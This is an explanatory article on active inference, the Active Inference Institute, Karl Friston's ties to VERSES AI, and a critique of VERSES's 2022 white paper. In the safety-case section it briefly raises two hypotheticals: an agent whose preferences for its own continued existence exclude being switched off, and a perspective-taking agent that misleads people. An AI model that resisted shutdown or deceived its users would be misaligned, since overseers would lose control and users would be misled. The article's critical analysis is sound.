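# The Active Inference Institute, Karl Friston and VERSES AI

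## Active inference, the Institute and the company

The Active Inference Institute is a volunteer-run non-profit that teaches and promotes active inference, a theory that an agent perceives, learns and acts by reducing the mismatch between its model of the world and what it senses. The theory's main architect is Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London. Friston has advised the Institute, and from 2022 he was also chief scientist of VERSES AI, a publicly traded Vancouver company that tried to build commercial AI on the theory. On 18 June 2026 VERSES AI (2026) announced that it would end its AI research and development and had accepted Friston's resignation.

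### The three parties

Friston made his name in brain imaging. A scanner produces a noisy picture made up of thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and researchers want to know which of them respond to, say, a flash of light. Friston's method, statistical parametric mapping, estimates the effect of the flash at each voxel and shows the results as a map of the brain. According to the biography in the Fields Institute's *Distinguished Lecture Series*, he also invented voxel-based morphometry, which compares brain anatomy, and dynamic causal modelling, which estimates how strongly brain regions drive one another. *Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025), a tribute for his 65th birthday, describes how these tools led to his later theory. To fit a dynamic causal model to scanner data, a researcher minimises a statistical quantity called variational free energy. Friston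 went on to propose that the brain does something similar with its sensory data. He then generalised this idea into the free energy principle, which holds that any system that persists can be described as if it minimised variational free energy.

By its own account, the Active Inference Institute (2024) began in 2020 as a handful of people who shared an interest in the theory and published a paper applying it to teams. They became Active Inference Lab in 2021, and in mid-2022 the lab took its present name and registered as a non-profit in Delaware. It applied for federal tax exemption in 2023 and obtained 501(c)(3) status, the American tax category for charities, in 2024. The application gives its mission as "developing, supporting, and promoting open science and integrative frameworks such as active inference", and lists education and research first among its activities. The Institute has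 run livestreams, courses, internships and a reading group for the field's 2022 textbook, which had reached its seventh cohort by 2024. Volunteers still did all of the work that year. The materials are free. According to the Active Inference Institute's *November 2025 Newsletter* (2025), that month's symposium drew more than 45 presenters. The Institute also advocates for the theory, hoping that people will one day use the term "active inference" as widely as "machine learning".

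VERSES's main product, Genius, was a software platform for building agents that predict and decide under uncertainty. It went on general release in April 2025 after private and public trials. In VERSES AI's *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly report to the American securities regulator, the company named its first target market as pension funds, insurers, endowments and other investors with more than $100 million under management. For these investors, Genius would project how different mixes of assets might perform over several years. The company planned to move into robotics and logistics later. Its shares began trading on Canada's NEO Exchange, now Cboe Canada, on 28 June 2022, and on OTCQX, an over-the-counter market in the United States, that October. They moved down to OTCQB, a lower tier, in July 2023. Cboe Canada suspended trading the day after the June 2026 announcement, according to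 Stockwatch's *Verses AI suspended by Cboe* (2026).

### Beliefs, surprise and free energy

The Active Inference Institute explains active inference to newcomers by comparing it to the guessing game Twenty Questions. The guesser has some idea of what the object might be, and each answer corrects that idea. The "active" part is that the guesser also chooses the next question. The formal theory describes this process using probabilities.

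An agent in the theory has a generative model, which is a probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world, *s*, produce the agent's observations, *o*. The model consists of a prior, p(s), which gives the probability of each hidden state before the agent observes anything, and a likelihood, p(o|s), which gives the probability of each observation if that state holds. "Surprise" is a technical term for −ln p(o), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to an observation. It is measured in nats, and is zero for an observation the model treats as certain and higher for less probable ones.

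To calculate surprise exactly, an agent has to add up every hidden state that could have produced what it observed. With two states that is trivial. In a realistic world it is hopeless, because the number of combinations explodes. Active inference therefore works with variational free energy, which *Active inference* (2019) defines as an upper bound on surprise:

F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

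Here q(s) is the agent's current belief, which assigns a probability to each hidden state, and p(s|o) is the belief given by Bayes' rule after the observation. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. So F is never less than surprise, and it equals surprise exactly when the agent's belief matches the one given by Bayes' rule.

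There seems to be a catch, since the formula contains the two things the agent cannot calculate. A little algebra turns it into an equivalent form:

F = KL[q(s) || p(s)] − E[ln p(o|s)]

where E is an average over the agent's current belief. Everything in this version comes from the belief and the generative model, both of which the agent already has. The first term grows as the belief moves away from the prior, and the second grows when the belief explains the observation badly. An agent can adjust its belief until the total stops falling without ever knowing the right answer in advance.

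Suppose that rain has a prior probability of 0.2, and that the street is wet with probability 0.9 if it rained and 0.1 if it did not. The agent sees a wet street. The probability of that observation was 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so surprise is −ln 0.26 = 1.35 nats. If the agent ignores the evidence and keeps its belief in rain at 0.2, F is 1.86. Bayes' rule gives a belief of 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69, which lowers F to 1.35, equal to the surprise. If the agent overshoots to a belief of 0.95, F is about 1.56.

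The agent can't get below 1.35 nats by thinking further, because that floor depends on its model and on what it saw, but it can change either of those. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) lists the options: an agent may revise its beliefs (perception), revise the parameters of its model (learning), or change the world and so its observations (action). Suppose the agent learns that a cleaning lorry often hoses down the street, and raises its estimated probability of a wet street without rain from 0.1 to 0.3. The same sight now carries only 0.87 nats of surprise. Action is odder, because on Friston's account a motor command is a prediction about what the body will feel, and the arm moves to make that prediction true.

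An obvious objection is that an agent that aims to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. This is known as the dark-room problem. The usual reply is that an agent's model includes expectations about its own condition. An animal that expects to eat will find an empty room more surprising the longer it stays there. This reply works, but a modeller who is free to choose those expectations can describe almost any behaviour as avoiding surprise.

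### Why such an agent may look before it acts

Variational free energy depends on an observation, so it cannot rank plans whose results have not arrived yet. For that the theory uses a second quantity, expected free energy. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) sets out the division of labour in the usual version of the theory: variational free energy governs perception and learning, while expected free energy scores plans. For a plan π, in its simplest form,

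G(π) = −(expected preference satisfaction + expected information gain)

and a lower score is better. Preference satisfaction is the logarithm of the probability that the agent's preferences assign to an outcome, averaged over the outcomes it predicts under the plan. Preferences thus take the form of predictions, and an outcome the agent wants is one it expects, by its nature, to meet. Information gain is the distance, again a KL divergence, between what the agent would believe about hidden states after the outcome and what it believes now. The agent adds up the scores for each future step of a plan and gives plans with a low total a higher probability of selection.

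In the rain example, the agent is about to leave the house and wants to avoid both getting wet and carrying an umbrella unnecessarily. Looking out of the window won't keep it dry, but will tell it more about the weather. About a quarter of the time the street will be wet, and the agent's belief in rain will rise from 0.2 to 0.69. Otherwise the street will be dry, and the belief will fall to about 0.03. Averaged over both cases, looking out of the window should yield roughly 0.25 nats of information, while looking at the wallpaper yields none. If two plans satisfy the agent's preferences equally well and only one starts with looking out of the window, that plan has the lower G. It still does if the delay makes it worse on preferences, as long as the difference is less than 0.25 nats. Once the agent is certain about the weather, looking provides no more information, so it leaves without doing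 so. This curiosity doesn't have to be programmed separately, because it comes from scoring plans by their effect on beliefs. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) presents this as a main difference from the simpler kinds of reinforcement learning, which assign value to states of the world.

A reward-maximising agent, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, pursues a numerical score that its designers supply. It can also explore, but *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) points out that designers often add the incentive to explore as an extra component. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of a text, with further training to make it useful. This process doesn't require an explicit list of hidden causes and their probabilities.

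### Three claims under one name

People who praise or attack "active inference" may mean different things by it, and evidence for one may not support another.

As mathematics, the free energy principle concerns systems with a boundary, called a Markov blanket, that separates their internal states from the outside world and lets the two influence each other only through sensory and active states. The as-if description follows from that definition. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), which Friston co-wrote, calls the principle "(almost) tautological" and compares it to the principle of least action in physics. One can look for errors in the proof or ask whether real brains and cells meet the definition, but no experiment can refute or confirm the mathematics, and no product can confirm it either.

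As a model of brains, however, active inference can be wrong. A particular generative model, combined with a particular account of how neurons carry out the calculation, yields predictions. The best-known candidate for the neural part is predictive coding, in which higher layers of the brain send predictions down and lower layers send errors back up. The cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman examines this version in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019). He finds the principle unobjectionable as mathematics but sees a difficulty with it as a theory. When the data do not fit, the fault could lie in the assumption that brains follow Bayes' rule, in the algorithm, or in the particular model. A defender can usually give up one of these and keep the others, so a failed test seldom settles whether the theory is wrong. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026)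 records a related complaint, that the theory's predictions hardly differ from those of its rivals, though it also cites recent attempts to tell them apart.

The third claim, that active inference is a good way to build useful AI, does not depend on the other two. An engineer can use the method whether or not neurons use it. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) derives such agents without the free energy principle, and replaces the two free energies with a single KL divergence that covers both perception and action. Even a perfect account of how the cortex handles uncertainty would not show that software designed the same way gives a pension fund better forecasts than the tools it already has.

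Active inference has a respectable but not spectacular academic record. According to the survey of earlier work in *Distributional Active Inference* (2026), active inference agents can solve standard reinforcement learning benchmarks, often about as well as the classical algorithms. Most of these agents also depend on a learned model of their world, and often on explicit planning, so they need a model that stays accurate several steps ahead. Such a model is easy to write down for a wet street but very hard for a warehouse or a bond market. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* argues that the approach suits robots in changing conditions better than the usual combination of separate modules, but the case rests more on the simplicity of a single objective than on any head-to-head result. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*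 (2026) appeared in November, five months after VERSES gave up.

People who promote the theory easily conflate its claims. In its 2024 account, the Institute applies active inference to everything "from elementary particles to planetary ecosystems", which is really the free energy principle under another name. It then recommends the framework for designing AI and public policy, partly because it is so general. But a description that fits every system gives no reason to choose one design over another. VERSES instead used a claim about brains to support a product for asset managers, telling investors that its software drew on "the way that the human brain learns and makes decisions". Even if that claim is true, customers still had to find out whether Genius worked.

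## Friston's roles at the Institute and the people it shared with VERSES

The Institute and VERSES promoted the same theory, the Institute to students and VERSES to customers and investors. Friston and several of his colleagues worked with both. He worked with the Institute first, answering its volunteers' questions in June 2021, more than a year before VERSES made him its chief scientist.

### The symposia

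The first Applied Active Inference Symposium, on 21 June 2021, consisted almost entirely of Friston answering questions. Members of the Institute, then called Active Inference Lab, had spent weeks preparing the questions in three groups: education, communication and tools. *1st Applied Active Inference Symposium* (Friston, Douglass and colleagues, 2021) is an edited transcript of the event.

In the education session, the volunteers showed Friston a dictionary of the field's terms that they were compiling in several languages. He had already commented on the first version. He told them to start from the generative model and trace each term back to the mathematics behind it. For teaching, he recommended toy simulations, small programs in which a student can watch an agent behave, because they "strip away the magic". He had found that some of the most creative work came from people who didn't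 worry much about the mathematics. He also reminded them that the free energy principle is neither right nor wrong, but a generative model of a particular person or animal can be wrong.

In the communication session, which turned to other fields, Friston suggested academic or commercial collaboration. He said the theory was never meant to replace existing ones, and that the volunteers should show specialists how their own methods fit inside it. Since many specialists had spent their careers on those methods and would resist, he advised finding entrepreneurs and young academics "before they have committed to a particular church". He also said active inference had to beat ordinary deep learning by an order of magnitude, which he called "easy to do" because most machine-learning benchmarks are really inference problems. That was optimistic, since active inference agents have often done only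 about as well as the classical algorithms.

He argued for keeping the software tools simple. He thought researchers had largely solved the problems of inference and learning, but not the problem of choosing the structure of a generative model, meaning which hidden causes to include and how they interact. He wished for a program that would let a user assemble a model and a simulated world, click "run" and see what happened. He also imagined a product, a robot that is genuinely curious about its owner.

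The last question was about modelling pandemics and economies, and Friston called his answer "deflationary". He said that good models of the data would be enough, and that there was no need to bring in the "high church" of the free energy principle, though it was tempting. He had spent more than a year modelling COVID-19 and had learned that dull details, such as which people were taking tests, could matter most in interpreting the case numbers.

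The second symposium, in 2022, was about robotics. The Active Inference Institute (2024) lists no speakers for it. Jean-François Cloutier, who programs simple robots that must learn to survive, took part, but it is unclear whether Friston did. Friston was on the programme for the third, on 22 August 2023, which the Active Inference Institute's *July 2023 Newsletter* (2023) announced as "Enacting Ecosystems of Shared Intelligence". The title closely echoes VERSES's 2022 paper on designing ecosystems of intelligence, which uses "shared intelligence" for people and machines that reason together. Mahault Albarracin and Conor Heins, who co-wrote that paper with Friston, were also on the programme.

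Friston opened the fourth symposium, on 13 November 2024, with a keynote on his latest research, according to *Exploring the Spatial Web Protocol at the 4th Annual Applied Active Inference Symposium*, a fellow presenter's account on HackerNoon. That presenter's talk dealt partly with the Spatial Web Protocol, a proposed standard for connecting devices, places and software agents that VERSES had helped develop, so the Institute's audience heard about the company's technology whether or not the company took part in the event. Albarracin also contributed to *Abstract Book for: 4th Applied Active Inference Symposium* (Kiefer, Tolchinsky and colleagues, 2024).

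The fifth symposium, held on 12–14 November 2025, had the theme "Industry". In its call for proposals, the Active Inference Institute (2025) promised a keynote and a panel with Friston, as in the year before. *Abstract book for: 5th Applied Active Inference Symposium* (Safron, Kiefer et al., 2025) lists him among the contributors. Afterwards the Institute began looking for people to help organise a 2026 symposium.

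### Adviser and legal member

Friston sat on the Institute's Scientific Advisory Board in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and was one of eight people who served in all three years. The board began with 16 members and had 34 by 2024. Its members are outside experts. *The Active Inference Institute and Active Inference Ecosystem* (Aguirre, Boik and colleagues, 2023) lists their tasks as giving guidance, reviewing grant proposals and advising on scientific integrity. Some also mentor interns. When the Institute invited applications for the 2026 board, it asked for anything from no time to a few hours a month.

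A Board of Directors, separate from the advisers, runs the Institute. It sets goals, oversees the work and makes sure the organisation complies with the law. Three officers handle daily business. The Institute's 2023 and 2024 accounts do not list Friston as a director or officer.

He was, however, one of its five legal members, along with Daniel Friedman, Alexander Vyatkin, Bleu Knight and Ivan Metelkin. Aguirre and colleagues call the five its "legal founding members", which dates Friston's membership to the Institute's registration in mid-2022. Legal membership may be a stronger position than a seat on the advisory board. Under Delaware's General Corporation Law, a non-profit's certificate and bylaws determine most of its members' powers. By default, each member has one vote, and the members elect the governing body.

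On those default terms, Friston would have held one of the five votes on who governed the Institute. He could not have controlled it, because its three officers, Friedman, Vyatkin and Knight, together held a majority. Membership also does not entitle anyone to a share of the Institute's earnings, because American law forbids a charity of this kind from distributing them to insiders. The Institute held an election for its second board of directors in December 2023, but its 2024 account does not identify the voters.

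The Institute also depended on Friston in ways unrelated to his formal positions. Its reading group studied the 2022 textbook he wrote with Thomas Parr and Giovanni Pezzulo. Its review of the field's literature gave particular attention to his papers, and its newsletter pointed readers to recordings of his research group's meetings. It would be odd to teach active inference without Friston's work, but this dependence made his reputation hard to separate from the Institute's subject.

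### The VERSES post and the shared people

VERSES appointed Friston chief scientist in late 2022, though accounts differ on whether this was in October or December. The company extended his "exclusive" contract in 2025. He was nevertheless on the Institute's programme that November, when VERSES's newsletter still called him its chief scientist (VERSES, 2025). The company announced his resignation from the post on 18 June 2026.

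At least four other people had links to both organisations:

| Person | At the Institute | Link to VERSES |
|---|---|---|
| Karl Friston | Advisory board, 2022–2024; legal member | Chief scientist, late 2022 to June 2026; 2022 paper; patent |
| Mahault Albarracin | Advisory board, 2024; helped organise a 2023 course | 2022 paper; patent; at VERSES in October 2025 |
| Conor Heins | Advisory board, 2024 | 2022 paper; patent |
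| Maxwell Ramstead | Advisory board, 2023 and 2024 | 2022 paper |
| Avel Guénin-Carlut | Advisory board, 2024; helped organise the same course | Gave "Verses Lab" as an affiliation in August 2023 |

VERSES filed US patent 12,393,581 with Friston, Albarracin and Heins as inventors. The patent is firmer evidence of a working relationship than a shared conference programme, because an inventor must have contributed to the invention. It doesn't show that all three were employees, or what any of them stood to earn from it.

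Their employers at the time are harder to establish, partly because researchers often have several. In November 2024 the Active Inference Institute listed Albarracin's affiliation as the Université du Québec à Montréal. Eleven months later the programme of the International Workshop on Active Inference, IWAI (2025), listed Albarracin at VERSES. On the Institute's 2024 advisory board list, Heins's name linked to a page at the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior, and Ramstead's to a list of publications. A researcher can have a university affiliation and a company job at once, as Friston has. Ramstead later co-founded Noumenal Labs, so the Institute's circle had ties to at least one AI company besides VERSES.

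### Partners and money

The Institute and VERSES shared people, but there is much less evidence of overlap between the organisations themselves. The Institute launched a partnership programme in spring 2024. Partners had to sign an agreement and contribute money or services, and in return could help shape the Institute's priorities. By November the programme had two partners, neither of which was VERSES. They were First Principles First, which promised projects that would spread and apply active inference, and Numen Games, which was building an educational role-playing game.

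By November 2024 the Institute had received less than $5,000 in small private donations, which came through PayPal, newsletter subscriptions and YouTube. It had applied unsuccessfully to the US National Science Foundation for a grant in 2023, and had two more applications pending in the autumn of 2024. A law firm handled its application for charitable status for free. The Institute described its budget as "minimal" in 2023 and relied entirely on unpaid staff. The donation total doesn't rule out a separate large gift, but an organisation with a wealthy corporate backer would hardly have operated this way.

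It is less clear whether VERSES sponsored the symposium in 2025. In its *September 2025 Newsletter* (2025), the Active Inference Institute asked organisations to sponsor the event, and in the November issue it thanked "Sponsors" without naming them. In August VERSES (2025) announced its sponsorship of a different event, the International Workshop on Active Inference, an academic meeting held in Montreal, alongside the self-driving car company Waymo. Albarracin was one of the workshop's two general chairs, and another VERSES employee helped to organise it. No comparable announcement links VERSES to the Institute's symposium that year.

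The Institute's choice of software also counts against the idea that it served as a sales channel. In 2024, its main programming group met weekly to learn RxInfer, a free package for building models of this kind. Genius was not among the Institute's listed projects.

### Conflict of interest

The Institute could have helped VERSES even if no money passed between them. A student who took its free courses learned that active inference was an important theory and that Friston was its leading authority. If that student later came across VERSES as a possible employer or investment, the company would benefit from a reputation the Institute had helped build. This could happen without anyone intending it. The Institute was also never a neutral judge of the theory, since promoting it is part of its mission.

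One reply, which is largely right, is that a small field has to share its experts. Aguirre and colleagues found that only 103 of about 1.77 million publications indexed in 2022 by PubMed, a database of biomedical research, matched the term "active inference". If the Institute had turned away everyone with a link to VERSES, it would have lost the theory's main architect and some of its most active researchers. The timing also supports this reply, because these people knew one another through the theory before VERSES appointed Friston. At the 2021 symposium, Friston mentioned his conversations with Ramstead and with John Clippinger, who later became one of the Institute's directors.

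Another reply is that the Institute's materials are open. By default, anyone may copy and adapt them for non-commercial purposes if they give credit and share the result on the same terms. This helps an expert check a lecture for mistakes, but it is much less useful to a beginner, who can't yet judge the lecture and would mainly want to know who employs the lecturer.

The Institute's disclosure on that point was patchy. The first page of its 2023 account gave Guénin-Carlut's affiliation as "Verses Lab". The 2024 list of advisers omitted everyone's employer, not only VERSES, and linked Friston's name to his University College London page. The 2025 symposium announcement, *5th Applied Active Inference Symposium* (Rahmannejad, 2025), named Friston as the keynote speaker without an affiliation, though the theme was industry and he held a senior post at VERSES. VERSES advertised that post widely,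 but a newcomer would have had to look it up.

None of this amounts to misconduct, and there is no evidence that anyone used a seat on the advisory board to steer the Institute towards VERSES. The field is small, so it makes sense to have these people as advisers, but the Institute should still name their employers, especially when advisers review grant proposals, some of which concern AI software. The usual safeguards are to print each adviser's affiliations and to have advisers sit out decisions that affect their company.

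American charity rules would not have required the Institute to do either. Applicants for federal charitable status must state whether they have a conflict-of-interest policy, but they don't have to have one. The tax authority's sample policy covers directors, principal officers and members of committees with powers delegated by the board, so it would not cover a purely advisory board. A charity that normally takes in $50,000 a year or less can replace the full annual return with a short electronic notice, which has no questions about conflicts.

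## The 2022 paper on designing ecosystems of intelligence

VERSES's research agenda came from a white paper about the next decade of AI, *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*. In it, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2024) argued that the most advanced AI would grow out of a network of people and machines that exchange beliefs, rather than one very large model. The paper first appeared in December 2022, and the 2024 citation is to a later version. All twenty authors, including VERSES's chief executive, Gabriel René, listed the company's research lab as an affiliation. VERSES Research Lab (2022) described the paper as its position and named two funders, VERSES and the Spatial Web Foundation, which was developing the communication standard that the paper recommends.

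### From existence to curiosity

"Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles" starts from the free energy principle, which treats anything that lasts as having a boundary with the outside world. To keep that boundary intact while the world changes, the thing must behave as if it could predict what will happen outside, which amounts to having a generative model. Observations that fit the model are evidence for it. The paper therefore defines intelligence as the capacity to gather evidence for a generative model of one's own sensed world, or "self-evidencing".

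Evidence in this sense rises with a model's predictive accuracy and falls with its complexity, so the best model is the simplest one that predicts well. "Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles" therefore concludes that AI built on active inference could learn from less data than today's systems and run without the graphics processors (GPUs) that machine learning normally uses. AXIOM, the research system VERSES released in 2025, still ran on a GPU.

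The definition is very broad. According to a footnote, the inside of a rock "knows" its surroundings are below the melting point of rock, though the paper doesn't count rocks as agents. The definition is too broad to show an engineer what to build, and the paper acknowledges that active inference doesn't specify how a particular system should maximise its evidence. For that, it looks to machine learning and neuroscience.

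The authors then reason that if an agent gathers evidence by keeping its model accurate and simple, it should choose plans of action that it expects to have the same effect. They say this leads to expected free energy, which includes a term for information gain, and that curiosity is therefore an "existential imperative."

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, had argued two years earlier that this doesn't follow. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) considers what happens when variational free energy is applied directly to the future. Variational free energy penalises a belief for moving away from the prior. Applied to the future, the same term penalises any plan that the agent expects to change its beliefs, so the agent would pursue its preferences while learning as little as possible. Expected free energy equals this quantity minus the expected information gain,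 so the agent's curiosity comes from the subtracted term. The three didn't object to using expected free energy, but they proposed replacing it with the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it wants, which produces the same curiosity from a clearer starting point.

Friston and Ramstead have a reply in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), which they co-wrote. It derives expected free energy from the probabilities of a system's whole path through time, and *Active inference and artificial reasoning* still relied on that derivation in 2025. The derivation has not settled the matter. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues examined four formulas that researchers treat as versions of one quantity. They found that one starting definition yields all four, given an extra assumption, but has no rigorous justification,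 while another has a justification but yields only two.

More recent work keeps ordinary variational free energy and changes the agent's model instead. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) adds "epistemic priors", extra factors that make informative actions and states more probable from the start. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the method to agents that are also learning how their world works. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) explains the motive for this approach. If the free energy principle is right, choosing a plan should itself be a case of inference and need no separate procedure. The mathematics unifies planning and perception, but researchers still chose those priors because they produce curiosity, so the assumption is now in the model instead of the score.

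The origin of the curiosity term matters for the paper's claim that active inference is a different foundation for AI, though an engineer may not care as long as the term is useful. In *A Retrospective on Active Inference* (2024), Millidge calls the theory "essentially isomorphic" to reinforcement learning and finds no "secret sauce" that would improve results on practical tasks. He still thinks it worth trying to scale up its more structured models. In the abstract for the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026), Ramstead, the white paper's second author, describes the free energy principle as potentially "extremely useful" but in some respects "yet to live up to the hype". Proponents have offered the principle as a theory of physics, mind, consciousness and meaning, and he remarks that these claims can hardly all be true at once.

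### Why a network, and how its members share beliefs

*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* argues from biology that AI should grow by joining many specialised agents, each with its own local knowledge, and not merely by adding data and parameters to one model. Its premise is that intelligent things usually consist of parts that are somewhat intelligent themselves. For example, a school of fish can follow changes in light that no single fish can detect, and cells build a body even though no single cell has the plan.

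This shows that networks can produce intelligence, but not that they do it better than a large model. "Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles" also counts a brain as a collective of neurons, and by that standard a single large neural network is already a collective.

*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* calls the intelligence of such a network, with people as full participants, "shared intelligence". It gives the example of an elephant in a dark room. One person feeling around would eventually find a tail, some legs and a trunk, and work out what the animal was. Six people calling out what they felt would work it out sooner, provided they had a shared generative model and a shared language, so that they all knew what a trunk was.

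A numerical example shows how the process works for machines. Suppose two cameras are looking for a fox that is by the hedge, by the pond or in the shed of a garden. Both start with the same belief about where it is, because it was last seen near the hedge. One camera watches the hedge and the other watches the pond. Each has an 80% chance of reporting the fox if it is in the place the camera watches, and a 20% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. In this example, neither camera reports a fox.

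| Belief about where the fox is | Hedge | Pond | Shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cameras at the start | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Hedge camera, after seeing no fox | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Pond camera, after seeing no fox | 62% | 8% | 31% |
| Correct combination | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| The two beliefs multiplied together | 44% | 11% | 44% |

The pond camera can send three numbers instead of its pictures: the probability of seeing no fox at the pond if the fox is by the hedge (80%), by the pond (20%) or in the shed (80%). The hedge camera multiplies its own probability for each place by the matching number, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Its most probable location for the fox is now the shed, which neither camera can see.

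In the last row, the pond camera sends its finished belief instead. Both cameras' beliefs already include the starting hunch about the hedge, so multiplying them counts the hunch twice and wrongly makes the hedge look as likely as the shed.

Repeating the exchange makes this worse. If two agents each think the hedge is 60% likely and the only alternative is the pond, one such exchange raises both their estimates to 69%, a second to 84% and a third to 96%, even though neither agent has seen anything.

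In *Federated inference and belief sharing*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2024), including Daniel Friedman of the Active Inference Institute, simulated this kind of exchange with three birds watching for a predator. Each bird could see about a third of the horizon. With communication, the third bird had located the predator by the third time step, rather than the fifth, when the predator came into view. The birds broadcast their finished beliefs but couldn't hear themselves, which stopped each from counting its own message again but not from counting a shared prior more than once.

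Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues at VERSES (2024) showed how much that matters in *Belief sharing*, where simulated agents searched for an object on a map. Two agents that couldn't move, and so couldn't learn anything new, became steadily more confident in their initial hunch. In another run, four agents began with a strong but false belief about the object's location. They went to that location, didn't see the object, and still couldn't rule the place out because the others' messages outweighed what they saw. Both problems disappeared when agents sent only the evidence from their latest observation. Yet over all starting positions, agents that shared beliefs found the object about as often as agents that shared only evidence, and both did better than agents that didn't communicate. Double counting is thus most dangerous when a group starts out wrong, and an average over many searches can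 hide this danger.

The same mistake can affect planning. Wu, Imani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference*, point out that robots with identical beliefs will all choose the same place as the most informative and go there. Correcting how they pool evidence afterwards doesn't help, because they have already made the trip. Wu, Imani and colleagues instead have the robots choose plans in turn, each announcing how much evidence it expects to collect so that the next can look elsewhere. This guarantees at least half the information that the best joint choice from the available plans would bring. In simulated tasks, the method recovered most of the value of central planning, and the resources it needed grew only in proportion to the size of the team.

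The Institute doesn't appear to have devoted a livestream to the white paper, though its 2023 symposium took up the theme.

### A common language for machines

Agents built by different companies would need to agree on what their messages mean. The white paper says a message must contain a probability distribution, identify what the distribution is about and state where it came from, which should include a location in space. It calls a modelling language and protocol with these features the first step towards shared intelligence, and cites a working group at the IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards.

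IEEE (2025) approved the standard, numbered 2874-2025, on 28 May 2025 and lists it as active. It covers ways to describe objects and activities, request information about a region of space, control access to devices and data, and write contracts that machines can carry out. René chaired the working group, and the text is identical in content to a document the Spatial Web Foundation supplied. According to VERSES, the standard passed with 94% support. It went on sale that August for $178, still titled "Approved Draft", as mystandards.biz's *Standard IEEE P2874 26.8.2025 preview* (2025) shows. By February 2026, the IEEE working group's calendar had no upcoming meetings, as expected for a group that has completed its only project.

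It is less clear whether this standard is the protocol the paper called for. In VERSES's newsletter, Friston wrote that the standard had been "carefully crafted" to support the passing of beliefs between agents, but IEEE's summary doesn't mention beliefs or probabilities. A network could use the standard to find a camera, check its permissions and pay for its data without exchanging any probability distributions. The standard's approval also doesn't show how many devices use it.

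### The safety case

*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* calls most current AI systems black boxes and gives two reasons why the systems it proposes would be safer. The first is that people could inspect them. An active inference agent with an explicit model records its beliefs and preferences separately, so an investigator could look up what it believed when it made a bad decision. *Active inference* adds that the decision rule is always the same, so odd behaviour can only come from wrong beliefs, unusual preferences or mistaken assumptions in the model.

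This would be valuable, because behaviour alone can be a poor guide to beliefs. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) tried to infer the motives and belief systems of artificial agents from hundreds of thousands of their decisions. It identified motives with 98–100% accuracy but belief systems with only 34%.

But the advantage depends on keeping the model easy to interpret. "Rain" is a clear entry, but a learned model of a city might have thousands of entries with no obvious meaning. To make Bayesian methods work at scale, Millidge recommends representing the probabilities with a neural network, but that would bring back much of the opacity the paper criticizes.

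Nor does being able to read an agent's goals make them good. Active inference expresses goals as a probability distribution over outcomes, and a designer can turn practically any reward r(o) into one:

p(o) = exp(r(o)) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives ln p(o) = r(o) − ln Z. Since ln Z is the same for every outcome, the preference part of expected free energy ranks plans exactly as the reward would. Suppose a shop gives its assistant a reward of 3 when a customer buys and 0 when the customer leaves. The equivalent preference is 95% for buying and 5% for leaving, and the theory doesn't rule this out even if the customer can't afford the purchase. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) treats reward and the logarithm of the preferred probability as interchangeable in this way.

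Champion and colleagues point out that some versions of the theory require an agent's preferences to match what it could observe under its model. In the earlier example, no belief about rain can make a wet street more than 90% likely, so the agent can't consistently give it a preference of 99%. This requirement limits how strongly an agent can prefer an outcome, but it doesn't make the goal any better.

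Friston and colleagues answer the objection about rewards by treating reward maximisation as a special case in which an agent has one very precise preference and hardly cares about anything else. Their agents would balance many preferences, so they should be less likely to pursue one target single-mindedly. Millidge's related argument for Bayesian methods, which I think is stronger, is that an AI that is properly uncertain about its goals has less reason to push any one of them to an extreme. With either approach, someone still has to choose the preferences. The white paper's description of them is not entirely reassuring, since it has an intelligent agent seek observations consistent with "its own continued existence". In the theory, this means staying in the states typical of that kind of system. Those states would include being switched off only if a designer remembered to add it.

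The paper's other reason is cooperation. It argues that agents that model one another can take each other's perspective, and it treats aligning AI with human values as part of a broader capacity for empathy. But an agent that can predict what a listener will believe can use that prediction to help her or to mislead her, depending on its preferences. The birds in the simulation never faced this choice, because they broadcast their beliefs automatically. Çatal and colleagues left adversarial settings to future research.

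The white paper warns that networks could settle into relationships like that of predator and prey, or lose their diversity of views, but it doesn't explain how to prevent either. It also says that active inference won't remove bias or abuses of power, and that addressing these problems requires regulation and social norms as well as better technology.

### The roadmap and its deadlines

The paper ends with stages of development, modelled on the readiness levels that NASA uses for new technology. Stage S0 is the existing state of the art, including deep learning. The other four would use active inference:

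| Stage | What defines it | Proof of principle | Deployment at scale | Time frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: Sentient | Chooses plans for information and preferred outcomes | Established | Provisional | 6 months |
| S2: Sophisticated | Plans by asking what it will believe after acting | Established | Provisional | 1 year |
| S3: Sympathetic | Models the perspectives of users and other agents | Provisional | Provisional | 2 years |
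| S4: Shared | Emerges from many such agents and people together | Aspirational | Aspirational | 8 years |

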